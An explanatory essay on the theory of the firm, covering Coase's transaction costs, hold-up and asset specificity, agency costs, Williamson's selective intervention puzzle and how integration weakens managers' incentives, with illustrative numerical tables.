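# The boundaries of the firm and the limits of merging independent agents

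## Why firms exist and what sets their boundaries

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that studies why firms exist, how large they grow, and which activities they carry out themselves. A car company can make its own seats or order them from a seat maker. A hospital can employ cleaners or hire a cleaning company. Such choices set the firm's boundary, the line between what it does under its own authority and what it buys from others. Bringing two separately owned activities under one owner is called integration. If integration saves money, it is not obvious why a market economy has millions of firms instead of one. The same puzzle arises for any independent agents, human or artificial, that could either trade or combine.

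### Coase's question

By the 1930s economists had a good account of how prices coordinate an economy with nobody in charge. If carpenters earn more in shipbuilding than in housebuilding, some of them change trades until the gap closes. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that this account fails inside a firm. A worker who changes departments usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because relative prices changed. A firm is in this sense a small planned economy inside a market economy. Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate economic activity.

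Coase found several explanations for why firms exist unconvincing. Some people may accept lower pay to work under direction, but most seem to prefer being their own master. Specialised work needs coordination, but prices already provide it. Coase accepted that a sales tax would encourage firms to form, since it applies to transactions between firms but not to the same transactions within one. He still found it hard to believe that taxes were the reason firms came to exist.

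Coase's answer was that using prices has a cost. A buyer has to find out what the prices are, then negotiate a separate contract for each deal. One long contract saves on repeated bargaining, but the further ahead buyers look, the less they know about what they will want. So they agree on general terms and settle the details later. Employment is the clearest case. For a wage, the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and this one contract replaces separate contracts with each person the worker has to work with. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, and writing, checking and enforcing a contract. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012) notes that Coase did not use the term in 1937.

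### The marginal rule

This answer raises the reverse question, which Coase also asked: "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?" He replied that organising work by authority is costly too, and that the cost may rise as the firm takes on more. Managers may find each additional transaction harder to organise than the last, and may make more mistakes about where to put workers and machines. A large firm may also have to pay more for some of what it needs, for instance because able people prefer running a small business to running a department of a big one.

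A firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

In a hypothetical example of the rule, a furniture maker needs seven services a year, including upholstery, delivery and bookkeeping. Arranging each one on the market costs $100, not counting the work itself. Organising the first one inside the firm costs $40, and each additional one costs $15 more than the one before.

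| Services inside the firm | Cost of organising the latest one inside | Cost of arranging it on the market | Total cost of arranging all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $700 |
| 1 | $40 | $100 | $640 |
| 2 | $55 | $100 | $595 |
| 3 | $70 | $100 | $565 |
| 4 | $85 | $100 | $550 |
| 5 | $100 | $100 | $550 |
| 6 | $115 | $100 | $565 |
| 7 | $130 | $100 | $595 |

The firm should bring four services in-house. Adding the fifth would leave its total cost unchanged, and adding the sixth would raise it. Providing every service in-house costs $595, while buying them all outside costs $700, so an owner who compared only these two options would bring too many in-house.

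The firm's boundary moves when the cost of either market dealing or internal organising changes. Suppose the telephone cuts the cost of every market deal by $30 and changes nothing else. The firm then stops at two services and is indifferent about adding the third. If the telephone instead cuts the cost of internal organising by $30, the firm can take in all seven. If both costs fall by $30, the boundary stays where it was. Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, but added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it helped market dealing more than it helped management.

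Coase's explanation for why there is more than one firm depends on the costs in the second column rising as a firm grows. He saw that if some transactions merely cost more to organise inside a firm than others, markets would survive, but a single firm could still own every activity that authority handles better. He offered the reasons above for why the cost of organising rises, and called his own discussion "brief and incomplete". Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, says more bluntly that Coase gave very little guidance on how to evaluate either the benefit or the cost of integrating one more activity.

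### The well in the desert and the well by the sea

Coase's idea had little effect for about twenty years. When economists did take it up, they found transaction costs everywhere, so anyone could use some form of them to explain any arrangement after the fact, as Oliver Williamson (2009) acknowledges in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. The rule needed a feature of the transaction that economists could identify beforehand and use to predict whether the transaction would take place inside a firm or on the market.

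Williamson and others gave most weight to asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. Crémer teaches it with an example of two oil wells, adapted from *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978). One well is in the middle of a desert, and a pipeline carries its oil to a refinery. The other is on the coast, and ships carry its oil away. When asked where common ownership makes more sense, about 90 per cent of Crémer's graduate students pick the desert.

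They are responding to specificity. The desert well, the pipeline and the refinery are useful only to one another. On the coast, a ship can load at another well, the well can fill another ship, and the refinery can take oil from elsewhere, so nobody's investment loses value if the three stop doing business together.

A prospector may have several pipeline companies to choose from before drilling in the desert, but only one once the well and the pipe are in place. Tadelis and Williamson stress this change from many bidders at the outset to mutual dependence afterwards. It makes hold-up possible, in which one party uses its partner's dependence to demand better terms after the partner has invested.

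Klein and colleagues argue that an independent pipeline owner could cut the price of crude at the wellhead to the cost of extraction. The producer would keep pumping because the price would still cover that cost, but it would never recover the money spent on exploration and drilling. The owner could also charge the refinery as much as oil from the next best source would cost. Producers and refiners can foresee this, so they will want a share in the pipeline before they invest in wells and refineries. A tanker owner could not do the same, because the customer would switch to another tanker.

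The amount at risk depends on the asset's next best use. The same paper gives an example in which the owner of a printing press rents it to a publisher, with printing included, for $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and the owner could get the equivalent of $1,000 a day by moving it elsewhere. If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, the first can push the rent down by almost $2,000 before the owner does better by switching. With no second publisher, $3,000 a day is at risk. The owner can also threaten the publisher, because a newspaper that cannot print tomorrow's edition has little power to resist the owner's demands.

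Hold-up matters more to economists than a simple transfer of money would, because people spend real resources guarding against it. They keep standby equipment and larger stocks, and they choose less specialised investments than would otherwise be best, to avoid being locked in.

A contract signed before anyone drills, fixing the price for the life of the well, would prevent hold-up if the parties could foresee everything and a court could enforce every term. Real contracts are incomplete, meaning they do not specify what happens in every circumstance. Nobody can list everything that might happen to an oil field over thirty years, and drafting, monitoring and litigation all cost money. Even a clear contract gives limited protection when a lawsuit takes years and the refinery needs oil this week. Hold-up therefore requires both an investment tied to one relationship and an incomplete contract.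 In that case, common ownership removes the motive, because an owner of both the well and the pipeline gains nothing by forcing worse terms on either.

The facts that Klein and colleagues report fit this reasoning fairly well. Producers and refiners commonly own oil pipelines jointly, in shares that roughly match the oil each sends through. Gas pipelines look economically similar, yet they often have independent owners. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to federal regulation of gas prices, which they argue already prevented hold-up. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

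*The Boundaries of the Firm Revisited* (Holmstrom and Roberts, 1998) raises a more serious caution. It describes independent suppliers in the Japanese car industry that design specialised parts and own the dies that stamp them, under short contracts that do not even fix a price. By the reasoning above, these suppliers are open to exploitation. The prospect of future business protects them, since a carmaker that abused one supplier would damage its reputation with the rest. Over eleven years, only three of roughly 150 firms left the association of Toyota's first-level suppliers. Specificity is a reason to integrate, but firms can sometimes deal with it and stay separate.

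### Principals and agents

Suppose the refinery buys the desert well. Nobody will now squeeze the price at the wellhead, but a salaried manager still has to run the well. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, describe the general relation, in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. The agent has their own aims and often knows more about the job than the principal. A manager might skimp on maintenance that no one will check for years, or hire a cousin.

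Agency cost is the loss that arises from this difference in aims and information. Jensen and Meckling divide it into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and steering the agent, including budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding is what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, for example by putting up money to forfeit in case of misconduct. The residual loss is the value still lost because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best. Adam Smith raised a similar worry in 1776, when he wrote that company directors, as managers of other people's money, would not watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners looking after their own.

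Jensen and Meckling find agency costs in all cooperative effort, outside firms as well as at every level of management within them. A well owner who hires an independent drilling contractor, for example, is a principal who has to worry about shoddy work. Foss and Klein (2005), in *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, explain why principal-agent theory cannot by itself explain the boundary of the firm. If contracts were complete, the refinery could write the same duties and rewards into an agreement with an outside supplier as into one with an employee, and it would make no difference who owned the well. Ownership matters when the contract has gaps, because the owner decides what the contract leaves open.

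### What stops a firm from growing

Hold-up gives the refinery a good reason to buy the well but no reason to stop there. Klein and colleagues recognise that an owner must weigh the saving against the cost of administering more assets, but they assume that this cost does not vary systematically with how specific the assets are. That assumption is enough to predict which activities a firm will take in first, but it does not explain why the cost exists or whether it grows. Crémer likewise says that specific capital accounts for a benefit of integration but does not help to identify its costs.

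Frank Knight, an economist at the University of Chicago, never revised his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, but he wrote new prefaces for its reprints, which *What Can We Learn about Frank Knight's Economic Theory from the Prefaces* (Emmett, 2019) examines. In the 1933 preface, which Coase quotes, Knight observed that the possibility of monopoly gain is "a powerful incentive to continuous and unlimited expansion". A firm that absorbs its rivals can raise its prices, so it has a motive to keep buying even where integration saves nothing. If competition is to survive, some equally strong force must make firms less efficient as they grow. Knight doubted that theory could identify such a force, and attributed the relation between size and efficiency largely to personality and historical accident. Coase answered that the costs of management rise as a firm grows. But it seems a giant firm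 could let every business it buys carry on exactly as before, in which case it is hard to see where the extra cost would come from.

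## Why one giant firm cannot copy small firms and improve on them

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Oliver Williamson (1985) asks why a large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. He turns the idea of a giant firm that leaves its businesses alone into an argument with explicit premises, which economists call the selective intervention puzzle. Each premise seems reasonable, but together they imply that one firm should own the whole economy.

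### From one merger to one firm

Suppose a furniture maker buys the workshop that upholsters its chairs, and the workshop's former owner stays on to manage it.

One premise, called replication, is that the new owner can run the workshop exactly as it ran when it was independent. The upholsterer employs the same staff, charges the furniture maker the same price per chair and keeps the same profit. If replication is possible, the merged firm can never do worse than the two separate firms did, because its owner can always choose to change nothing.

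The other premise is that the owner can practise selective intervention, which means overruling the workshop only when doing so raises the joint gain of the two businesses. In most months the furniture maker has no reason to intervene. But occasionally a hotel wants two hundred chairs in a hurry, and the two businesses together do best if the workshop drops its other jobs at once instead of haggling over a rush price. Even trivial savings are enough for the argument, such as Crémer's examples of sharing a stationery supplier or a parking lot.

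This reasoning applies however big the buyer is and whatever the two businesses make. The merged firm can therefore buy a timber yard on the same terms, then a rival furniture maker, then a shipping line. Williamson applies the argument to mergers between suppliers and customers, between competitors, and between firms in unrelated trades, where the only gain may be better management of their cash. No merger lowers the total and some raise it, so repeated mergers would end with a single firm. If the argument held, only antitrust law and similar restraints would prevent this.

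The economy contains millions of firms, so at least one premise must be false. The false premise is hard to identify because several respected explanations of why firms stay small assume that an owner has to manage whatever it owns. Knight thought in 1921 that uncertainty limited the size of firms, since nobody could adequately manage a business of indefinite size and complexity. Williamson replies that putting two competing firms under one owner adds no uncertainty, and may remove some, since they no longer have to guess each other's moves. The old managers can keep any decision they make best.

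He rejects an earlier explanation of his own on the same ground. In 1967 he had argued that information degrades as it passes through the layers of a large organisation. In an experiment by the psychologist F. C. Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, each copying the previous version, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. A firm that sends every decision up through many layers will have this problem, but a firm that lets its units decide for themselves has much less information to send.

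Economies of scale do not fully explain the limits of merging either. An independent workshop may be cheap because it serves many customers, but it could keep serving them under a new owner. Williamson concedes in a footnote that rival furniture makers may not want to order from a workshop that a competitor owns. Losing those orders would be a real drawback of merging, though a defender of the argument could reply that the firm should buy the rivals too.

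### The four promises

The scheme works only if both sides can rely on certain promises, four of which Williamson lists in his Nobel lecture. The owner promises to let the acquired unit keep its net receipts. The unit's manager promises to take due care of the assets, which now belong to the owner. The owner also promises to intervene only when it expects a joint gain, and to report that gain candidly and divide it as agreed. None of these promises is self-enforcing, because whoever makes it will at some point have both a reason to break it and a way to hide the breach.

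The promise about receipts is meant to preserve a high-powered incentive, which lets a person keep most of the gain from extra effort, as an independent owner does. But net receipts are what remains after charges, and the furniture maker now controls the accounts. It sets the price at which the workshop supplies the rest of the firm and decides how much depreciation and overhead to charge the workshop. Before the merger, an upholsterer who disliked the terms could take the machines elsewhere. Afterwards, the furniture maker owns the machines and can reassign a manager who objects. Williamson advises the seller to discount the promise heavily and to get full value for the assets at the outset.

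He borrows an example from Branko Horvat about a computer centre in a socialist enterprise. The centre could not cover its costs, so the enterprise's council let its staff share in any improvement on previous years. Nobody expected much, but a gifted new manager produced phenomenal results. The council then set aside its decision of a year earlier and distributed the surplus as it saw fit, saying it had not known the centre could do so well. The centre went back to making losses. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that the promise can fail without any false accounting, since the council broke it openly once keeping it had become expensive.

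The upholsterer, as manager, agrees to take due care of the machines, but has already been paid for them and still keeps the workshop's profit. Running the machines hard and skipping maintenance raises this year's profit, and the owner or the next manager pays for the repairs. The owner can inspect the machines, but this adds a cost that didn't exist when the upholsterer owned them. The owner also discovers neglect late and has difficulty proving it.

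New England manufacturers tried something close to Williamson's scheme around 1900. Under "inside contracting", the firm provided floor space, machinery and materials, and a contractor hired the workers and made the product for a negotiated piece rate. Contractors did not take proper care of the equipment, and they held back improvements in production until they had settled their next contract. Owners sometimes decided that a contractor was earning too much and sought to correct this when the contract was renewed. Williamson presumes that these problems are why the system died out.

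If the workshop keeps its own receipts after the merger, as an independent firm would, the furniture maker's promise to intervene only for joint gain becomes hard to keep. The furniture maker can still profit at the workshop's expense, so it regains the motive for hold-up that common ownership was supposed to remove. For example, it can declare a false emergency and demand rush work at the ordinary price. Under the terms Williamson set out in 1985, a manager who refuses such an order can be dismissed.

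The promise to report and share the gain has a similar weakness. The furniture maker knows what the hotel paid for its two hundred chairs, but the upholsterer does not. An owner who must hand over part of the gain has a reason to understate it.

All four promises would hold if an outside arbiter could enforce them at no cost. Williamson points out that this "costless arbiter" would have to know the true wear on the machines and a fair price for chair covers that perhaps no other customer buys. It would also have to judge whether the owner really expected a joint gain when it gave the order. To divide that gain, it would have to know what the workshop would have earned if the owner had left it alone.

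A manager who knows that the owner has broken a promise still has to convince somebody with the power to act. Williamson therefore requires common knowledge among the owner, the manager and an arbiter, meaning that all three know the facts and each knows that the others know them. He complains that economists widely assume that common knowledge between the owner and the manager is enough.

Actual courts are a long way from this. They hear disputes between firms over late delivery or poor quality, but refuse to hear the same disputes between divisions of one firm. The upholsterer could try to sue over the terms of the sale, but Williamson considers courts a costly and highly imperfect way to police internal prices and cost charges. For most purposes the firm has the final say in its internal disputes, so complaints about the owner's promises go to the owner.

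### What the doubt costs

A merger can lose value even when every intervention is a good one. Suppose the furniture maker and the workshop are together worth 100 a month as separate firms. In one month out of ten, a common owner would add 30 by coordinating them. If the managers expect the owner to meddle, they put in less effort and hide more of what they know, and the value of an ordinary month falls to 95.

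| | Nine ordinary months, each | One month with a coordination gain | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Merged, all promises believed | 100 | 130 | 103 |
| Merged, managers expect meddling | 95 | 125 | 98 |

Ideal integration is worth 103, as the two premises imply, but doubt about the owner's promises lowers this to 98, less than the firms earn separately. All of the loss comes from what the managers expect; the owner in the bottom row intervenes only once in ten months, and for a good reason.

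Let *p* be the share of periods in which coordination helps, *g* the gain when it does, and *L* the loss per period from weaker effort and lost candour. Merging pays only if *p* × *g* is greater than *L*. Here the expected gain is 3 and the loss is 5, so merging does not pay. If coordination helped in three months out of ten, the expected gain would be 9 and the merged firm would be worth 104. That is less than the ideal 109, but the owners would still be right to merge.

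This partly fills the gap that Coase left, because *L*, unlike his cost of organising, need not rise as the firm grows. It only has to stay above zero while the gains from coordination shrink. Those gains will shrink if the firm first buys the businesses that depend on it most and then those with which it has little to coordinate. Crémer reads Williamson in much the same way, arguing that the benefit of integrating increases with asset specificity but the damage to incentives does not.

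Williamson's best example of a large firm failing to replicate a small one is Tenneco, then the largest conglomerate in the United States, with almost 100,000 employees. Late in 1980 it bought Houston Oil and Minerals, an aggressive exploration company with 1,200 employees. Tenneco agreed to keep the company intact as an independent subsidiary and offered its staff special pay and bonuses to stay. The package took a long time to work out, and a Tenneco vice president explained that the firm had to apply the same standard of compensation to everyone. Meanwhile, independent oil producers were offering the staff royalties on whatever oil they found. Although Tenneco had every reason to want the arrangement to succeed, by October 1981 the subsidiary had lost 34 per cent of its managers, 25 per cent of its exploration staff and 19 per cent of its production staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep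 it as a distinct unit. Some of these people might have left anyway, and the figures include no comparison with a similar company that stayed independent.

### Whether owners can't hold back or won't

In a 1999 message to the Extropians mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that by this argument a merged firm "couldn't do any worse" than separate firms, since merging only creates new options. He suggested that if merged firms do worse anyway, the cause might be weaker oversight by a single board, less information for investors, the difficulty of creating something like stock options on one subsidiary, or a chief executive who meddles to look useful.

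Hanson later made the comparison more exact in *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the "firms" scenario, a dozen public companies each have their own chief executive, board and investors. Each company publishes accounts and ties its chief executive's pay to its performance. In the "divisions" scenario, the same dozen units belong to one company, and the people who would have been chief executives are division managers. The company collects the same accounting data on each division and gives each manager the same incentives, as far as it can. It issues tracking stocks, whose returns each follow a single division, so that investors can still back one unit and not another. The company's chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating the divisions and otherwise leaves them alone. Hanson asked why the divisions should perform any worse than the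 firms.

The economist Arnold Kling offered Hanson several suggestions. Chief executives overrate their ability to make better decisions than a decentralised system would. Large firms offer positions of very high status, which some people want for their own sake. And a company that decentralises cannot control the risks that one unit takes, as happened at the insurer AIG. Hanson found these suggestions thoughtful but not fully satisfying.

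Hanson sorted the possible answers into "can't" and "won't". If the answer is "can't", a giant firm that copies small firms as far as it can still falls short, because a division cannot reproduce the accounts, investor scrutiny or incentives of an independent firm. Outsiders may also respect a division manager less than a chief executive, so the job attracts different people. If the answer is "won't", a giant firm could run its divisions like independent firms, but few chief executives will choose to. Hanson found the second answer more plausible. A chief executive who mostly leaves the divisions alone has little to do and should perhaps earn less than the division managers, which is awkward for their superior. Firms that need active leadership should pay more for it, but nobody is sure how much a given firm needs. A chief executive can therefore argue for higher pay by being busier than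 is good for the firm.

Hanson's "won't" is an incomplete explanation by itself, because shareholders who would gain from a restrained chief executive could look for one and write the pay contract accordingly. Hanson himself did not think the obstacles to this sounded insurmountable. They are harder to overcome because division managers can also see the temptation to interfere. If managers expect chief executives in general to interfere, one who sincerely means to hold back cannot prove it, and the value of an ordinary month falls to 95 before anyone has meddled. Predictable unwillingness therefore has the same effect as inability, and it is one reason Williamson's promises can't be made credible.

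### How strict the impossibility is

Head offices do sometimes step in and improve matters, although Williamson and his followers often speak of the "impossibility" of selective intervention. *Cognition and Motivation in the Theory of the Firm* (Foss, 2003) argues that only costless selective intervention is impossible. *More on Selective Intervention* (Foss, 2011) adds that the claim is a conjecture that a firm cannot grow indefinitely by this method, because commitment problems eventually use up the gains. The puzzle requires only this weaker claim, which matches the inequality above.

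Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, also finds Williamson's reasoning loose. Careless use of machines and manipulated accounts help explain why integration is costly, but they do not directly show that intervention is costly. Intervention itself is costly because it may break promises, such as promises to reward innovation in full or to leave promotion prospects unchanged.

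Part of *L* comes from misunderstanding. An owner can overrule a unit for good or bad reasons, and the staff have to guess which. Foss (2003) notes that they will sometimes guess wrong. They may think a head office is grabbing control when it takes back powers to deal with a real crisis, or mistake a real grab for crisis management. People also come to see their discretion as something the firm owes them, and they resent losing it more than they enjoyed gaining it. So *L* can be positive even if the owner never intervenes for a bad reason.

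Firms can reduce the loss from managerial interference, though. *'Tying the manager's hands'* (Foss, Foss and Vázquez, 2006) compares the problem to restraining a king, whose power to grant a right is also the power to take it away. Managers can stake their personal reputations on leaving staff alone. Strong trade unions also discourage interference, as do employees who control important assets. Foss (2003) adds that a firm can require junior managers to get approval from above before they overrule anyone, and that several layers of hierarchy may help by distorting information on its way up, which leaves the people at the top too poorly informed to meddle with confidence.

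How much a firm's weak promises matter also depends on how well courts enforce contracts between firms. Williamson's comparison makes the market look better than it is if it assumes good enforcement. Foss (2006) suggests that where courts are slow or corrupt, an owner's promise inside a firm may be more reliable than a contract between firms, so vertical integration should be common in such countries.

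Peter Klein, Foss's co-author on *The Theory of the Firm and Its Critics*, thinks the owner has to convince customers, as well as its managers, that it will not interfere. *Another Cost of Selective Intervention* (Klein, 2006) gives the example of Blue Moon, a popular "craft" beer that belonged to Molson Coors, North America's third-largest brewer. Its marketing department went to great lengths to hide the connection. Similarly, McDonald's was the majority owner of the fashionable restaurant chain Chipotle before Chipotle went public. Klein infers that customers do not believe a large parent can own a small business without interfering. However, drinkers who did not know who owned Blue Moon evidently liked the beer, so the brewer may have come close to replicating a small producer but been unable to persuade anyone that it had. Some customers may also just dislike large companies.

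Recent evidence complicates the assumption that intervention demotivates people. *More on Selective Intervention*, in the newsletter Notes from a Strategy Scholar, describes a study by Foss and three colleagues at a large European financial services company. They twice surveyed 528 subunits from 48 corporate functions, such as IT and human resources. Where the subunits of a function agreed that headquarters intervened often, they carried out headquarters' strategies better. Foss's explanation is that frequent, visible intervention becomes predictable and shows what headquarters takes seriously, whereas rare intervention leaves people wondering what it means. If so, an owner that steps in only one month in ten may have chosen the pattern that unsettles managers most. But the study covered a single company and measured how well units implemented headquarters' plans, not whether they would have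 been worth more as independent firms, which is what the puzzle is about.

### The owner who stays in the game

By 2010 economists had built several formal models in which integration has drawbacks. Some rely on gaps in contracts, others on who holds authority or what the owner can observe, and one family relies on staff lobbying head office. Crémer argues that in all of them the drawbacks arise because the principal "stays in the game" after signing the contract and cannot commit to behaving as an outside customer would.

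In the standard model of older contract theory, the principal offers a contract and only the agent makes decisions after that. An owner who makes no further decisions can offer the workshop the same contract as before the merger and get the same result, so replication always succeeds. In newer models, both sides act after signing, so whoever designs the contract must consider the principal's later incentives as well as the agent's.

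Crémer says he first understood the issue from a 1997 paper by Fahad Khalil, in which a contract lets the principal audit the agent but cannot fix how often. Suppose an owner threatens to audit a manager frequently, and the threat stops the manager from cheating. Each audit then costs money and finds nothing, so the owner is tempted to stop. The manager can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters cheating. A good contract therefore has to give the owner a reason to keep auditing, and it will differ from the contract that would be best if the owner could be trusted to do so anyway.

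A merger changes what the owner does later in one of two ways. It may make new actions possible, such as altering the workshop's accounts, or it may change the payoff from actions that were already possible, as when a party bargains harder because it now controls the machines. In both cases, an instruction to carry on as separate firms cannot recreate the old situation, because one party now has different options or incentives. In Crémer's view, good intentions would not be enough to solve the problem, because it arises from the owner acting after the contract is signed, whatever the owner's aims.

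The surest way for a firm to commit to not managing a workshop is not to buy it. Williamson compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens. A firm that turns down mergers with only small expected benefits avoids the later temptation to manage the businesses it would have acquired.

Crémer also separates two readings of the puzzle that other writers often treat as one. Foss and the economist Scott Masten stress that owners cannot limit themselves to light intervention that helps. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts stress that a central management cannot reproduce the incentives of independent ownership, which is a failure of replication. A merger can make things worse, as in the bottom row of the table, only if replication fails. Suppose the furniture maker could leave the workshop entirely alone but, once it began to intervene, could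 not stop at one month in ten. It could then choose never to intervene, and the merged firm would earn 100, the same as the separate firms.

In practice, one weakness can produce both failures. An owner who cannot resist a bad intervention cannot credibly promise never to intervene, so managers will expect intervention and act accordingly from the first day. Crémer does not always distinguish the two readings. His diagnosis describes what a successful explanation must contain but leaves open which of the models best fits a given case.

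### Why merge at all?

A similar argument seems to show that no merger is ever worthwhile. Suppose the furniture maker and the workshop could earn more by merging. They could get the same gain by signing a contract that commits each of them to act exactly as it would if they had merged. Crémer calls this a sort of reverse selective intervention puzzle. His answer is again that the two arrangements cannot provide the same incentives, because both parties go on making decisions after they sign.

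Williamson had already given a concrete example. Within a firm, one division may supply another at cost plus a margin and change its output on request without an argument. Two separate firms can also sign a cost-plus contract, but an independent workshop supplying a furniture maker can leave and take its assets with it. It therefore has a reason to buy machines and train staff at the furniture maker's expense, then use them to compete for other customers. The contract could forbid the workshop to serve anyone else, but courts are often reluctant to enforce such terms.

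Costs are also harder to check in an independent workshop than in a merged firm. Employees of a merged firm share its fortunes, and some will tell an internal auditor where to look. In an independent workshop, every cost that the customer's auditor disallows comes out of the workshop's own profit, so its staff unite to protect it. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, whose model of ownership was one of the first formal answers to the puzzle, assume instead that any audit an owner can carry out on a subsidiary can also be carried out on a separate company. Williamson objects that even if the auditor can examine the same books, people in a separate company will not help as much.

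Nineteenth-century American business offers some support. Telegraph companies tried limited cooperation in the 1850s, then divided the country into six regions with one company in each and pooled their business where the lines overlapped. The arrangement ran into difficulties, and the six companies merged into three and then, in 1866, into one, Western Union. Railway federations broke down partly because members misreported the weight of freight and the distance it travelled. These agreements were cartels that their members could not enforce, so they were weaker than the contract Crémer imagines. But unreliable information was also an obstacle. Manufacturers who bought stock in one another's companies to see the books still could not be sure the books were accurate, and they too ended up merging.

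## How integration weakens incentives

Economists give several reasons why the managers of an acquired business may stop working as hard. A dishonest owner who controls the accounts can shrink a reward after a manager has earned it. Even honest owners find it hard to punish bad results when they see a business from the inside, and some deliberately weaken rewards because strong ones would draw effort into the wrong work.

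### The power of an incentive

The power of an incentive is the share of an extra dollar of gain that goes to the person whose effort produced it. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, writes a simple pay contract as *w* = *s* + *by*, where *y* is the result, *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the bonus rate. The power of this contract is *b*, whatever the salary. The incentive of a hospital director on a flat $400,000 a year has a power of zero, while that of a café owner who clears $30,000 has a power of one, because the owner keeps every further dollar of profit.

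Williamson uses "high-powered incentive" to mean a claim on net revenue held by someone who can affect the receipts or the costs. A sales representative who earns commission on gross sales has a good reason to sell more but none to save on travel.

Car sales show where high-powered incentives are useful. Many customers want to trade in an old car when they buy a new one, so someone has to judge what the old one is worth. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, thought manufacturers used independent dealers because managers in large companies lacked the skill for this kind of trading. Williamson thinks the problem is incentives. An employee who makes a very profitable deal may not get to keep the gain, and one who overpays for a trade-in can find another job, whereas an independent dealer keeps the gains and bears the losses.

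Under full-power incentives, a person keeps all the profit but also bears all the bad luck. In the standard model that Gibbons reviews, the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + *rσ²c″*), where *r* is the person's aversion to risk, *σ²* is the variance of the luck, and *c″* measures how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. But a customer can also share risk with an outside contractor, by paying part of the price as a fixed fee. Risk is therefore a reason for weak incentives in general, but it doesn't explain why incentives should weaken when a workshop changes owners.

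### An owner who keeps the books

In a 1990 paper that Crémer discusses, Michael Riordan held that a firm has integrated a workshop when it runs the workshop's management controls, the systems that record costs and measure performance. By this definition, a furniture maker that only leases a special machine to an independent upholsterer has not integrated the upholsterer, even though it owns the machine.

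The owner in Riordan's model gains better information about costs but can no longer credibly promise large rewards. In this very simple model, whenever the owner owes the manager anything, it manipulates measured performance to avoid paying. Managers expect this, so promising them a large bonus does not make them work harder.

Crémer explains in *Vertical Integration* (2025, a translation of a 1995 article) that an honest owner would also have trouble measuring what a division earns. An independent firm has to make enough profit to survive, and it calculates that profit by well-established rules. In a larger company, head office pools many expenses and divides them among the divisions. If the furniture maker and the workshop share a warehouse, there is no single correct way to split the rent. A manager who cannot tell an arbitrary charge from a hostile one will be reluctant to let much of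 their pay depend on the division's reported profit.

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows how much surplus can be lost when incentives weaken. A manager chooses a level of effort *e*, which produces a gain of *e* and costs the manager *e*²/2 in time and trouble. A manager who keeps a share *b* of the gain will choose *e* = *b*, because any further effort would cost the manager more than their share of the added gain. The surplus, which is the total gain minus the cost of effort, is then *b* − *b*²/2. It reaches its maximum of 0.50 when *b* = 1, as for an independent owner.

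If integration lets the new owner divert a fraction *m* of the gain by adjusting charges and internal prices, the manager expects to keep only 1 − *m* of it. The manager then reduces effort to 1 − *m*, which lowers the surplus by *m*²/2.

| Fraction the owner can divert | Manager's effort | Surplus | Loss from integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
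| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.420 | 0.080 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.180 |

With *m* = 0.4, the surplus falls from 0.50 to 0.42, so integration is worthwhile only if coordination adds more than 0.08. The loss is the value of the work the manager no longer thinks worth doing. It excludes the diverted money, which only moves from the manager to the owner. The loss rises with the square of *m*, so it is small when the owner might take a tenth of the gain and four times as large when the owner might take a fifth.

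The owner could try to compensate by promising the manager more than the whole gain. If the owner will divert 40 per cent of the bonus, promising 167 per cent of the gain leaves the manager with the equivalent of the full gain. This works only if the owner diverts the same fraction of a larger bonus, but a larger bonus gives the owner more reason to divert it.

Concern for the future may restrain the owner more effectively. Firms rely heavily on relational contracts, understandings that people keep because they value the relationship more than what they would gain by breaking their word. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) shows that integration changes the temptation to break these understandings. An owner who will need the manager's goodwill next year may leave most of the gain to the manager, so *m* depends on the relationship as well as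 on who controls the accounts.

Accounting practice suggests that owners do limit their interference to some extent. Baldenius (2009), in *Internal Pricing*, reports that the head office of a company with several divisions usually chooses a method for setting internal prices but doesn't get involved in pricing individual products. Division managers' pay depends mostly on their own division's profits. Paying managers this way would be strange if owners always took the reward back, as they do in Riordan's model.

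The supplying division can also cheat. Companies often base an internal price on a standard cost, and Baldenius notes that the supplying division often sets or influences that standard and inflates it. If a chair cover costs $20 to make and the workshop reports $30, the furniture maker's sales division will order too few covers, because it turns down any use worth less than $30. The workshop may report an even higher cost once it sees that the sales division has invested in a product that needs its covers, so divisions can hold each other up even when they have the same owner.

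### Sharing the credit

Even with accurate accounts, a division may have to share the reward for a success. Williamson imagines a buyer that suggests an improvement to its supplier, which then does most of the work and bears the cost. An independent supplier that succeeds can refuse the buyer's request for a fair share of the profit. Inside a firm, the request is harder to refuse because head office can grant it and a large pay gap between divisions causes resentment. If the project fails, the supplying division can argue that it deserves relief because the buyer proposed the project. In the illustrative model, a supplier that expects to keep half the gain puts in half the effort, and the surplus falls to 0.375.

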